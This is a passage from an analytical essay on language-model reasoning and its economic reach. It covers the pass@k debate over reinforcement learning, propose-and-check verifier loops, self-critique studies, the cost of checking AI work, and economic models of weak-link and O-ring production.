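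Kambhampati explains such successes by saying that a model absorbs many examples of proof steps and stitches together a plausible result, which something else can then verify. He doubts that a model really describes its reasoning before it gives a solution, because that would be harder than guessing the solution. He and Mitchell also told Quanta Magazine that models often do well because ordinary software guides and checks them. Such software can't explain the unit distance proof if Bubeck's account is right. The stitching explanation is also incomplete, because most combinations of plausible steps are invalid proofs, and this proof was valid when the model finished it.

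Mitchell's worry that models may be right for the wrong reasons hardly applies to a checked proof, because a proof contains the reasons why its answer is right. She compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein shapes, which relies on complex statistical associations that nobody understands but that seem to work. An AlphaFold prediction, however, is only an answer. Results are weaker in fields where answers are harder to check.

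The 2026 proofs show that language models can produce solutions nobody has already written. The unit distance proof may well recombine known techniques, but so does much human mathematics.

### Pass@k and what training adds

Kambhampati attributes much of the progress in mathematics to training on problems with checkable answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. The second view is plausible because the training can reward a correct answer only if the model already produces one some of the time.

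The usual measure in this dispute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. A high pass@1 means that a model is reliable. A high pass@k at large k means only that a correct answer is somewhere within its range. Suppose a base model, one that has had only pre-training, has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After further training, it has a 90% chance on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20:

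| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

In this invented case, training made the model far more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained on checkable answers, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained versions did better when k was small, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained versions' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded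 that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions, however, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives further evidence that at least some of the gain from reinforcement learning is already available in the base model. Karan and Du left the model's weights unchanged and used a sampling procedure that favours whole answers to which the model assigns high probability. On several tests, this nearly matched or beat reinforcement learning.

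### Replies to Yue and colleagues

One objection is that large values of k reward lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME, the olympiad qualifying exam, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a solver who guesses 256 times has about a 23% chance of hitting the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if its written reasoning was correct too. By this stricter measure, the trained model they studied stayed ahead at large k on some mathematics tests. However, the judge of the reasoning was another language model, which can make mistakes. Guessing also can't explain Yue and colleagues' results in programming, where a random program has almost no chance of passing the tests.

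Longer training also seems to matter. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model was weak. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, pass@128 stayed the same or fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The original model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, so it was not strictly a base model.

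The clearest evidence of a new skill comes from an artificial task. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of operations on strings of letters, with meaningless names so that the model could not have seen them before. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, then g(f(abc)) is ccbbaa. After the model had learned the separate operations, reinforcement learning on combinations of two taught it to apply new combinations, including longer ones. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations.

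Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025, a different Yue) suggest how both sides could be right. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, they trained models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what pre-training had covered. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only on problems that were difficult for the model but not out of reach. If the training problems were too easy, it mainly made the model more reliable, and if they were too hard, the model learned little. A developer could therefore extend a model's range gradually by training it on harder problems as it improves.

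Even if training only shifts probabilities, it can greatly improve a model's chance of solving a long problem. Suppose a proof needs 200 choices in a row and a base model makes each one correctly half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about 6 in 10^61, so no feasible number of attempts would be enough. If training raises the accuracy of each choice to 99%, the chance becomes about 13%. The base model could already produce the proof in the sense that it gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, but this explains very little because the same is true of every other proof.

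Pass@k is therefore informative only when k is a number of attempts that someone could practically run. Outsiders can't use it to compare the models behind the 2026 proofs with their base models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models.

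## Checking answers, and work where answers are hard to check

A correct answer among 100 attempts is of little use to a person who can't tell which one it is. To address this problem, Kambhampati proposes letting a language model guess freely, because it can generate ideas on almost any subject, and using other software to check which guesses are right.

### Propose, check and try again

Kambhampati and colleagues named this arrangement LLM-Modulo in the same 2024 paper that argued language models can't plan by themselves. For a request such as a week's trip on a fixed budget, it works as follows:

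1. Software turns the request into a prompt that lists the constraints, the available flights and hotels, and the required format.
2. The model proposes an itinerary.
3. One program checks the format. If it can read the itinerary, other programs check the constraints, such as the total cost or whether the traveller is in the right city on the right day.
4. If a check fails, a controller combines the complaints into a new prompt, together with the request and the failed itinerary, and the model tries again.
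5. The loop ends when every check passes or when it reaches a set number of rounds.

If the checks are sound, the system never returns an itinerary that breaks one of the constraints they cover, though it may return nothing. The model affects only how often a good candidate appears. A second language model can judge softer requirements such as style, but without a guarantee. People help write the rules once for each kind of problem and help fill in the details of each request. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop because repeated prompting takes too much time and a person who knows the answer may steer the model towards it without noticing.

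The measured gains are now history. With a sound plan validator, accuracy on Blocksworld reached 82% within 15 rounds. On the obfuscated version it reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan for the validator to accept. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested four scheduling tasks with a limit of ten rounds:

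| Task | GPT-4o, one attempt | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel with a budget and preferences | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a free slot in calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

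The loop helped much less on the hardest problems. On trips through ten cities, GPT-4o solved 6 of 200 with it and none without it.

The tests came with checking programs, which few offices have. But GPT-4 Turbo could write programs that worked as well after small corrections, so building checkers may take little work for tasks like these. A more serious limit is that the guarantee covers only what the programs check. The aim of the meeting task was to see as many friends as possible, but the programs checked only the format and whether times and places conflicted.

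### Models as their own critics

Developers wouldn't have to write checkers if the model could check answers itself. For many problems, checking should be easier than solving. People who couldn't solve a sudoku, for example, can still confirm that a finished one is correct. Kambhampati's group doubted that this argument applies to language models, because if a system retrieves its answers, there is no reason to expect checking to be easier for it than solving.

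*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains, allowing up to 15 rounds. One domain was the Game of 24, in which the solver combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. Another was graph colouring, in which it gives each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points have the same colour.

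| Domain | One attempt | GPT-4 criticises itself | Sound verifier names the first error | 15 fresh attempts, sound verifier, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-criticism lowered accuracy in every domain except plain Blocksworld. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, often citing links that did not exist, so the system passed over right answers and ended with later, wrong ones. In two of the domains, fresh attempts did about as well as attempts with feedback, so much of the benefit came from making many guesses and choosing among them reliably.

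Later work has overturned part of this. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-critique raised the Blocksworld accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 49.8% to 89.3% with no outside verifier. A perfect verifier would have given 91.5%. On an obfuscated version of Blocksworld, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 37.8%. The model was from 2024, so newer training can't explain the gains.

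The instructions made much more difference. The prompt gave Gemini the rules of the domain and told it to go through the plan action by action, checking each action's conditions and writing down the resulting state. On a harder set of problems, this raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. Accuracy reached only 57.5% when the prompt left out the rules and the procedure and simply asked for a careful evaluation, so Gemini's checking helped little without them.

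Tests on newer models show a similar split between tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to review their answers. One task was to set variables to true or false so that a set of logical conditions all hold, which is hard to solve but easy to check. All five models improved on it, with Claude Haiku 4.5 rising from 75.6% to 93.6%. Reviewing turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of problems. On expert-level exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers and spoiled 9.3%, so its accuracy barely changed.

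Whether a second look pays also depends on how accurate the first one was. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this as

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × S,

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that the model repairs and S the share of right answers that it spoils. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. But 89% of its first answers were right, so it had far more to spoil than to repair, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. At the same rates, a model that started at 60% would have gained almost 11 points. Across 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading test and in 10 of 28 on school mathematics.

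Developers can also train a model to check answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged both their own and other models' solutions much more accurately after such training. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that smaller open models judging written proofs of competition problems were at most about 10% less accurate than the leading models, though up to 25% less consistent. With specialised prompts, one of the smaller models, Qwen3.5-35B, matched Gemini 3.1 Pro.

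So the finding of Stechly and colleagues no longer holds for problems with explicit rules, but it still largely holds for questions where the model has nothing definite to check its answer against. None of these studies covers GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, which may be better at checking their own work.

### Moving the checker into training

Kambhampati sees reasoning models as applying the LLM-Modulo approach during training instead of when the model is used. In both cases, a model guesses and a program checks the result. LLM-Modulo discards a failed guess and has the model try again, while training on checkable answers changes the model's weights so that later guesses are more likely to pass. Kambhampati and colleagues describe this as compiling the verifier's signal into the model. They partly anticipated this in 2024, when they suggested that plans approved by sound checkers would make good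 training data.

The move gives up the guarantee, because nothing checks the trained model's answers when somebody uses it, but it lets the model attempt problems for which the user has no checker. On this account, models should improve fastest where programs can score millions of answers, and Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that this would explain their steady progress in code and mathematics. The pattern is real, but it isn't evidence that models retrieve answers rather than reason. A student with an answer key for only one of two subjects will also learn that subject faster, whether the student reasons or memorises.

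Even where a model already has the skill, someone usually has to check its work, and that costs money.

### What checking costs

Suppose a person can do a task for h dollars. An AI attempt costs a, checking it costs v, and it succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person does the task after all. The expected cost is a + v + (1 − p)h, which is less than h only if

p > (a + v)/h.

If h = $100, a = $2 and checking costs $10, delegation saves money once the AI succeeds more than 12% of the time. If checking costs $80 instead, because the reviewer has to redo most of the work, the AI has to succeed more than 82% of the time. If checking costs more than $98, even a perfect AI would save nothing as long as someone checked its work.

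Cheap checking also makes retries worthwhile. With a $10 check and a 50% success rate, making one attempt and giving the task to the person if it fails costs $62 on average. Retrying until an attempt passes costs an average of (a + v)/p, or $24, if the attempts are independent. The break-even success rate is still 12%, but the savings above it are much larger.

So far the check has been perfect. Suppose instead that it misses a share m of the wrong answers, and each missed error later costs L. A failed attempt then costs (1 − m)h + mL on average instead of h, and the condition becomes

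p > 1 − (h − a − v)/((1 − m)h + mL).

| Cost of the check | Share of errors missed | Cost of a missed error | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | None | – | 12% |
| $80 | None | – | 82% |
| $10 | 1 in 10 | $1,000 | 54% |
| $10 | 1 in 10 | $5,000 | 85% |

A quick check that misses a tenth of expensive errors can therefore require a more accurate AI than a slow check that misses none. Skipping the check is usually even worse. If the AI is right 90% of the time and an undetected error costs $5,000, the average cost is $502 without a check, $92 with the slow $80 check and $71 with the quick $10 one. These figures assume that the person never makes a mistake. If people's errors are also expensive, a less accurate AI can be worth using.

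Using a second model as the checker reduces v but probably raises m. This is worthwhile for a travel plan with explicit rules, but not for an opinion that nobody will test until it fails.

### Research as a test of carry-over

Developers can't write a checker for every problem, so it matters whether the skills models learn on checkable problems carry over to the rest. AI research is a useful test case because some of its steps produce a score within hours and others depend on judgment.

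The most favourable result comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems from AI research. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. The same coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so differences in programming skill don't affect the score. Each run stops after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a specialised AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four experts attempted the problems, at least two on each, and the best expert attempt on each problem set the standard.

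Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, needing less than half the experimental computing to reach the same score. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The efficiency estimate is rough because it rests on only eight problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' computing efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

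In Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, models ran no experiments at all. They saw two proposals for AI safety research and had to predict which one experienced researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues built the test in three stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions.
2. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
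3. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. Guessing would agree 50% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the leaders on tests of agents.

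Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Their judgments also depended too much on how well a proposal answered its question, which they were instructed to ignore. On the 74 pairs that came from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

The human figure also calls for caution. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that people beat chance only after talking to each other, which the models could not do. The reply was that both points were correct, but that more reasoning effort is the fairer way to give a model extra thought. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so agreement doesn't show that a judgment was right.

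*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals with the papers published in the same field in 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the literature up to 2025. The proposals matched the field's broad directions, but they matched its concrete approaches much less closely. The comparison measures resemblance, so a brilliant idea that no one else had would count against a model.

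These results support different conclusions mainly because the models got different feedback and were held to different standards. In TasteVal, each experiment produces a result that can guide the next choice, much as a checker's feedback does in LLM-Modulo, and the standard is the best of a few experts on each problem. The models in TASTE had no feedback and had to match a judgment that experts reached only after discussion.

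TASTE is the most direct evidence on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to work that is hard to check. Models that do very well on checkable tasks showed almost none of that advantage on TASTE, but it is one small test, and each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The result counts against the idea that training on checkable answers quickly improves judgment everywhere, though it is too noisy to rule out slower progress.

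### Design, law, medicine and management

Most professions contain both kinds of work, so a whole field has no single place on a scale from cheap to costly checking:

| Field | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Whether a part fits or a client likes a draft | Whether a brand will still appeal in five years |
| Law | Whether a cited case exists | Whether a contract will hold up in a dispute |
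| Medicine | Whether a dose is within the permitted range | Whether a treatment was the best one for this patient |
| Management | Whether a budget adds up | Whether a reorganisation was a good idea |

Much design work is easy to check. A client can reject a logo in seconds, and an online shop can show two versions of a page to different visitors and compare sales. Failed drafts waste little time or money, so a model that succeeds one time in five may already be worth using.

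In law, a program can confirm that a case exists, but a lawyer has to study it to know whether it supports the argument, and that may take nearly as long as finding it. When it does, v approaches h in the formula, and only a very reliable model saves money.

Medicine has many good checks, such as scans and blood tests, but a missed error can be disastrous and a doctor can't simply retry on the same patient. The loss from a missed error, L, therefore matters most. A hospital might reasonably use AI to suggest diagnoses that a test can confirm long before it lets the same system choose a treatment alone.

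Management is the hardest kind of work to classify because often nobody ever finds out whether a decision was right. A reorganisation takes years to show results, and the company can't see how it would have done under the alternative. Developers therefore also lack a clear signal for training models. Managers may still use AI, since they can't measure the quality of human decisions well either, and they may accept advice that merely sounds good.

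Slow checking also limits what a team gains when AI speeds up only the easy part of its work. If a research team spends two days on an idea and eight days testing it, an AI that supplies ideas instantly raises the team's output by only 25%. Halving the testing time instead would raise it by 67%.

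## The inference from reasoning ability to economic reach

Most professions mix work that is easy to check with work that isn't, so skill at reasoning does not translate directly into economic reach. Many people still argue straight from one to the other. The sceptical version runs as follows:

1. Language models cannot reason reliably beyond their training data.
2. Most valuable knowledge work requires such reasoning.
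3. Their economic reach will therefore stay narrow.

The expansive version has the same form:

1. Language models reason generally.
2. Knowledge work consists of reasoning.
3. Their economic reach will therefore soon be nearly complete.

### Who holds these views

Gary Marcus comes close to the sceptical argument in a 2025 post for Communications of the ACM. He wrote that the generalisations of neural networks "tend to break down outside" the range of examples they trained on, and concluded that a business "can't simply drop o3 or Claude into some complex problem" and expect reliable results. But he expected language models to stay useful for coding, brainstorming and writing, which make up a good deal of office work. Kambhampati, whose research Marcus praised in the post, told him that the models' failure to learn algorithms reliably was "not a complete deal killer on their use".

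The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, holds the expansive conclusion. He expects AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" within a few years. But he doesn't get there by equating knowledge work with reasoning. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls it "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and infer that it can automate all white-collar work. GPT-6, he says, "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". (The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar reward.)

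Patel thinks models will soon do AI research well and produce more general successors, because developers mostly care whether a new training method works, and experiments can measure that. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" in mathematics, and replies that AI research depends less on such questions. One reader objected that somebody first has to define a model's goals. Patel answered that good measures of general progress exist, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. This is a poor example for his case, because GPT-6 had nearly solved ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in September, yet Patel still couldn't use it as a video editor in November.

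Two opinions from 2025 show how loosely reasoning ability and economic reach are connected. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) said of the reasoning models of the time, "It's actually reasoning!", but thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped there. He also quotes Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who expected AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled and the models lacked general intelligence, because companies could easily collect data on those tasks. They disagreed about whether such data can replace learning on the job.

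### New work and familiar work

Both arguments start from an overstated premise. Models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so they can sometimes go beyond their training data. But models that excel at problems whose answers can be checked did little better than chance at judging research proposals, so it is too strong to say that they reason generally.

The claim that valuable work requires reasoning beyond the training data depends on what counts as new. Take an accountant who prepares tax returns:

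| Kind of novelty | Example |
|---|---|
| New details, familiar method | An employee with one salary and different figures from last year |
| Familiar methods in a new combination | A client who emigrated, sold a business and inherited a house in the same year |
| A new kind of problem | A new tax that no court or tax office has interpreted yet |

Official statistics classify work by occupation and industry, not by novelty, so nobody can say with confidence how much paid work falls in each row. Routine tax returns and unusual combinations presumably take up far more of most accountants' time than problems without precedent. Models can now often combine known methods, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when it wrote long plans for newly generated tasks. If most knowledge work needs only known methods, the sceptics' second premise is false, and a system that never invents a method could still have a wide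 economic reach.

The remaining work may still take a long time to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data improves the automated tasks and makes further tasks possible to automate. Even when automation eventually becomes complete in the model, the share of tasks that people do shrinks only as a power of time. Suppose that share is 1/√t after t years. It falls to 50% in year 4, 25% in year 16 and 12.5% in year 64, so each halving takes four times as long as the one before. The result is theoretical, and a system that learned from very little data would weaken the assumption behind it.

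### Polanyi's paradox

Economists had a different theory of which work computers could do, and it wasn't based on reasoning ability. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face, for example, but can't state the rules they use. Such knowledge is called tacit, while knowledge that can be written down, such as a recipe or a tax table, is called explicit.

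The economist David Autor named the observation Polanyi's paradox in a 2014 paper and used it to explain which jobs resist automation. Programmers had to give a computer explicit rules, so they could automate only work that people understood well enough to describe. Computers therefore took over much of bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production. People kept the jobs that rely on judgment, persuasion and creativity, which tend to pay well, and those that rely on physical adaptability, such as cleaning and care, which tend to pay badly. Autor saw machine learning as a possible way around the paradox, but found its results uneven at the time.

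In a 2021 essay for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati noted that babies recognise faces and handle objects long before they can reason formally, whereas AI systems played chess and applied expert rules long before they could see. Learning from large amounts of data later gave these systems tacit skills, but Kambhampati complained that researchers had gone too far by making systems learn even what people could tell them. One research team had trained a system on billions of examples of Rubik's Cube instead of giving it the simple rules. He compared this to a new employee who insists on working out the company's standard procedures by watching rather than being told them.

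Language models proved much of Autor's prediction wrong for office work. Nobody can write down complete rules for a persuasive letter or a tactful reply, but models learned to produce both from examples. The prediction held up better for physical work, where no comparable store of examples existed. Language models also address part of Kambhampati's complaint, since a company can put its refund policy in the prompt and an agent will usually follow it.

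Polanyi's paradox now applies to fewer tasks, but those that remain are hard to automate. Millions of people have put examples of good business letters on the web, but almost no one has recorded what a particular client means by "punchier". Autor saw the obstacle as nobody being able to state the rules, whereas for a language model the obstacle is that there are too few examples and no automatic check to learn from.

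### Valuable systems that may not reason

Melanie Mitchell's comparison of language models with AlphaFold counts against the sceptics' conclusion. Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes without knowing how it reaches them, and its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Mitchell and Pavel Izmailov both told Quanta Magazine that people in the 1990s found it hard to imagine brute-force search beating the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. If a system's answers are good enough, users will pay for them whatever they think of the process.

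However, AlphaFold and chess engines each work in only one field, roughly as a sceptic would predict for systems that don't reason generally. Chess also suggests that greater ability may not bring matching economic value, since engines play far better than any person but audiences still pay to watch people play.

A collection of narrow skills could cover a lot of work, though, and developers are assembling one. Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises a skill such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates tasks by how well they suit this kind of training. It predicts that the cost of machine work will fall where an environment is cheap to build and success is easy to score, but notes that the savings in wages must cover the cost of the environment.

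Suppose a training environment for one task costs $5 million and the trained model costs almost nothing to run. If 20,000 people each spend 100 hours a year on the task at $40 an hour, their wages come to $80 million a year, and the environment pays for itself in about three weeks. If only 50 people do the task, their wages come to $200,000 a year, and the environment takes 25 years to pay for itself. Narrow training can therefore reach common tasks quickly but may never reach rare ones. If skills carry over from one task to another, a single environment can serve many rare tasks, and their combined wages could justify its cost.

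Patel treats the supply chain for teaching models specific skills as evidence against general ability, because this preparation would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job. But preparation can be useful even for a model that learns on the job. Employers prefer applicants who already know Excel, even though people can learn it at work. Teaching a skill once may also be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately.

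### Good reasoners that fail at a job

Patel's main objection to the expansive argument is that people are useful mostly because they improve with practice. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These tasks don't require original reasoning, but he rated the results 5 out of 10. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked, while the models did not improve from one session to the next.

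Patel compares correcting a model through its prompt to teaching the saxophone through written notes. The teacher sends a student home at the first mistake and writes notes about it, and a new student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the notes get, no student learns the instrument. Patel complains that a model can take advice but can't turn experience into skill, which is nearly the reverse of Kambhampati's 2021 complaint that systems could learn from examples but not take advice.

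Patel's evidence is his own experience with older models. He found that a model's suggestions improved after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but the improvement vanished when the session ended. GPT-6's results on ARC-AGI-3 show much stronger learning within a session when the harness retains the model's reasoning. However, a game lasts hours and signals clearly when a level is complete, whereas an editor learns over months from vague remarks. Patel's objection is weaker than it was in 2025, but these results don't fully answer it.

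Some obstacles have nothing to do with learning. A model may lack context because the decisive conversation took place in a corridor. It can't walk through a warehouse to count the stock. It can't take legal responsibility, which is a large part of some jobs. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* points out that an accountant signs the audit that banks and regulators rely on, and bears the legal risk. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%. About a decade later the United States had 1.6 million of them, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 5% growth through 2034. It projected a 6% decline for bookkeeping and accounting clerks, who mainly record and reconcile transactions.

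The need for accountability is a stronger reason to keep requiring a person's signature than to keep the same number of people signing. If AI prepared the files, one accountant might responsibly sign many more audits. Lawmakers could also let a company accept liability for its software.

Radiology is a more puzzling case. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Willison (2025), says he knows of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists is growing. He suggests that economists' model of jobs as bundles of tasks may be incomplete. Rising demand for scans or licensing rules might explain the growth just as well. But he is right that people underestimate other people's jobs. They readily believe that an unfamiliar job consists of a short list of well-defined tasks, though few would agree that their own does.

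### Weak links

Suppose a consultant writes reports, and each report consists of ten tasks that take an hour each. AI speeds up nine of them, and the consultant still does the tenth by hand:

| Speed-up on nine tasks | Hours per report | Output compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| 2 times | 5.5 | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.9 | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.09 | 9.2 times |
| Without limit | 1 | 10 times |

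If a job consists of ten one-hour tasks and AI can speed up nine of them, output can rise at most tenfold, however fast the AI is, because the tenth task still takes an hour. If AI could speed up only five of the tasks, the limit would be twofold. Economists call this weak-link production, since the slowest necessary task limits total output.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that economic growth will speed up dramatically only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit output however well the others are done. For example, computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines' productivity at individual tasks has historically grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, a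 machine's productivity doubles relative to a person's in about 24 years, so most of the benefit of automating a task arrives long after the machine takes over.

The limit applies only while the tenth task stays with people. A firm might redesign the work so that it no longer needs that task, as supermarkets did with self-service checkouts. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks, and attributes much of the disagreement to different beliefs about how general AI's abilities will be. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to their views of bottlenecks.

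### O-rings and the last task

Quality can be a bottleneck as well as speed. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives everyday examples, such as a cook who follows most of the recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat. If AI does nine tasks at 99% quality and the tenth at 50%, the overall quality is about 46%.

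Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands over one task can spend more time on the others, which they call the focus mechanism. As an invented example, suppose a lawyer has six hours for document review, strategy and negotiation, and that two hours on a task give a quality of 0.7, three hours 0.8 and six hours 0.95.

| Who does what | Quality of the whole |
|---|---|
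| The lawyer does all three tasks | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34 |
| AI reviews documents at 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.38 |
| AI reviews documents and plans strategy, both at 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.34 |

In one example, an AI is worse than a lawyer at reviewing documents, but using it for review improves the result because the lawyer has more time for the other tasks. Having the AI handle strategy as well would undo the gain. Comparing AI and people one task at a time would miss both effects. Gans and Goldfarb also show that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even if the technology improves smoothly, and that workers' income can rise when only some tasks are automated. They conclude that exposure indices, which add up task scores, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way.

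EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* applies the mechanism to a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the final tenth of a job. That tenth may become more valuable as the other tasks disappear, but the worker benefits only if extra attention improves the remaining tasks and customers want the better or cheaper service.

People don't necessarily keep every task they do better than AI, either. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) study work done in a sequence of steps. Suppose three steps cost $10, $3 and $10 when a person does them and $2, $4 and $2 when AI does, and that a person must spend $3 on checking each time AI hands work back. If the person does the middle step, the total is $13, including two checks. If AI does all three steps, the total is $11 because only one check is needed, even though the person does the middle step for less.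 Demirer and colleagues also found that, in practice, AI is more likely to do a step when it does the neighbouring ones. Being better than AI at a single step therefore protects a person's work less than AI being unable to do that step at all.

### The question for a forecaster

The process inside a model matters to an economic forecast mainly as a clue to where the model will fail next. A forecaster doesn't need to know whether that process counts as reasoning, since AlphaFold can be valuable without reasoning and Patel's transcripts came out badly even with reasoning.

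The forecaster needs to know how much quality a model loses when a task differs from its training, and how much data, instruction, practice and checking it takes to restore that quality. Of the definitions of reasoning in use, Chollet's comes closest to this question because it concerns how efficiently a system learns new skills. Since one task can hold up a whole job, the forecaster needs this information for the tasks that do so, and an average over all the job's tasks can mislead. If each of those tasks needs its own training environment, AI will spread one task at a time and reach rare tasks last. If a model can learn the tenth task from a few weeks of ordinary feedback, the tenfold limit no longer applies.

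## How well models do paid work

Several research groups now give models samples of paid work and compare the results with a professional's. Scores vary widely between tests. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed about 21% of the freelance projects in one test. In another, it met 65% of the requirements for a set of office tasks, but the testers would have rejected or revised every piece of its work.

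### Office tasks from 44 occupations

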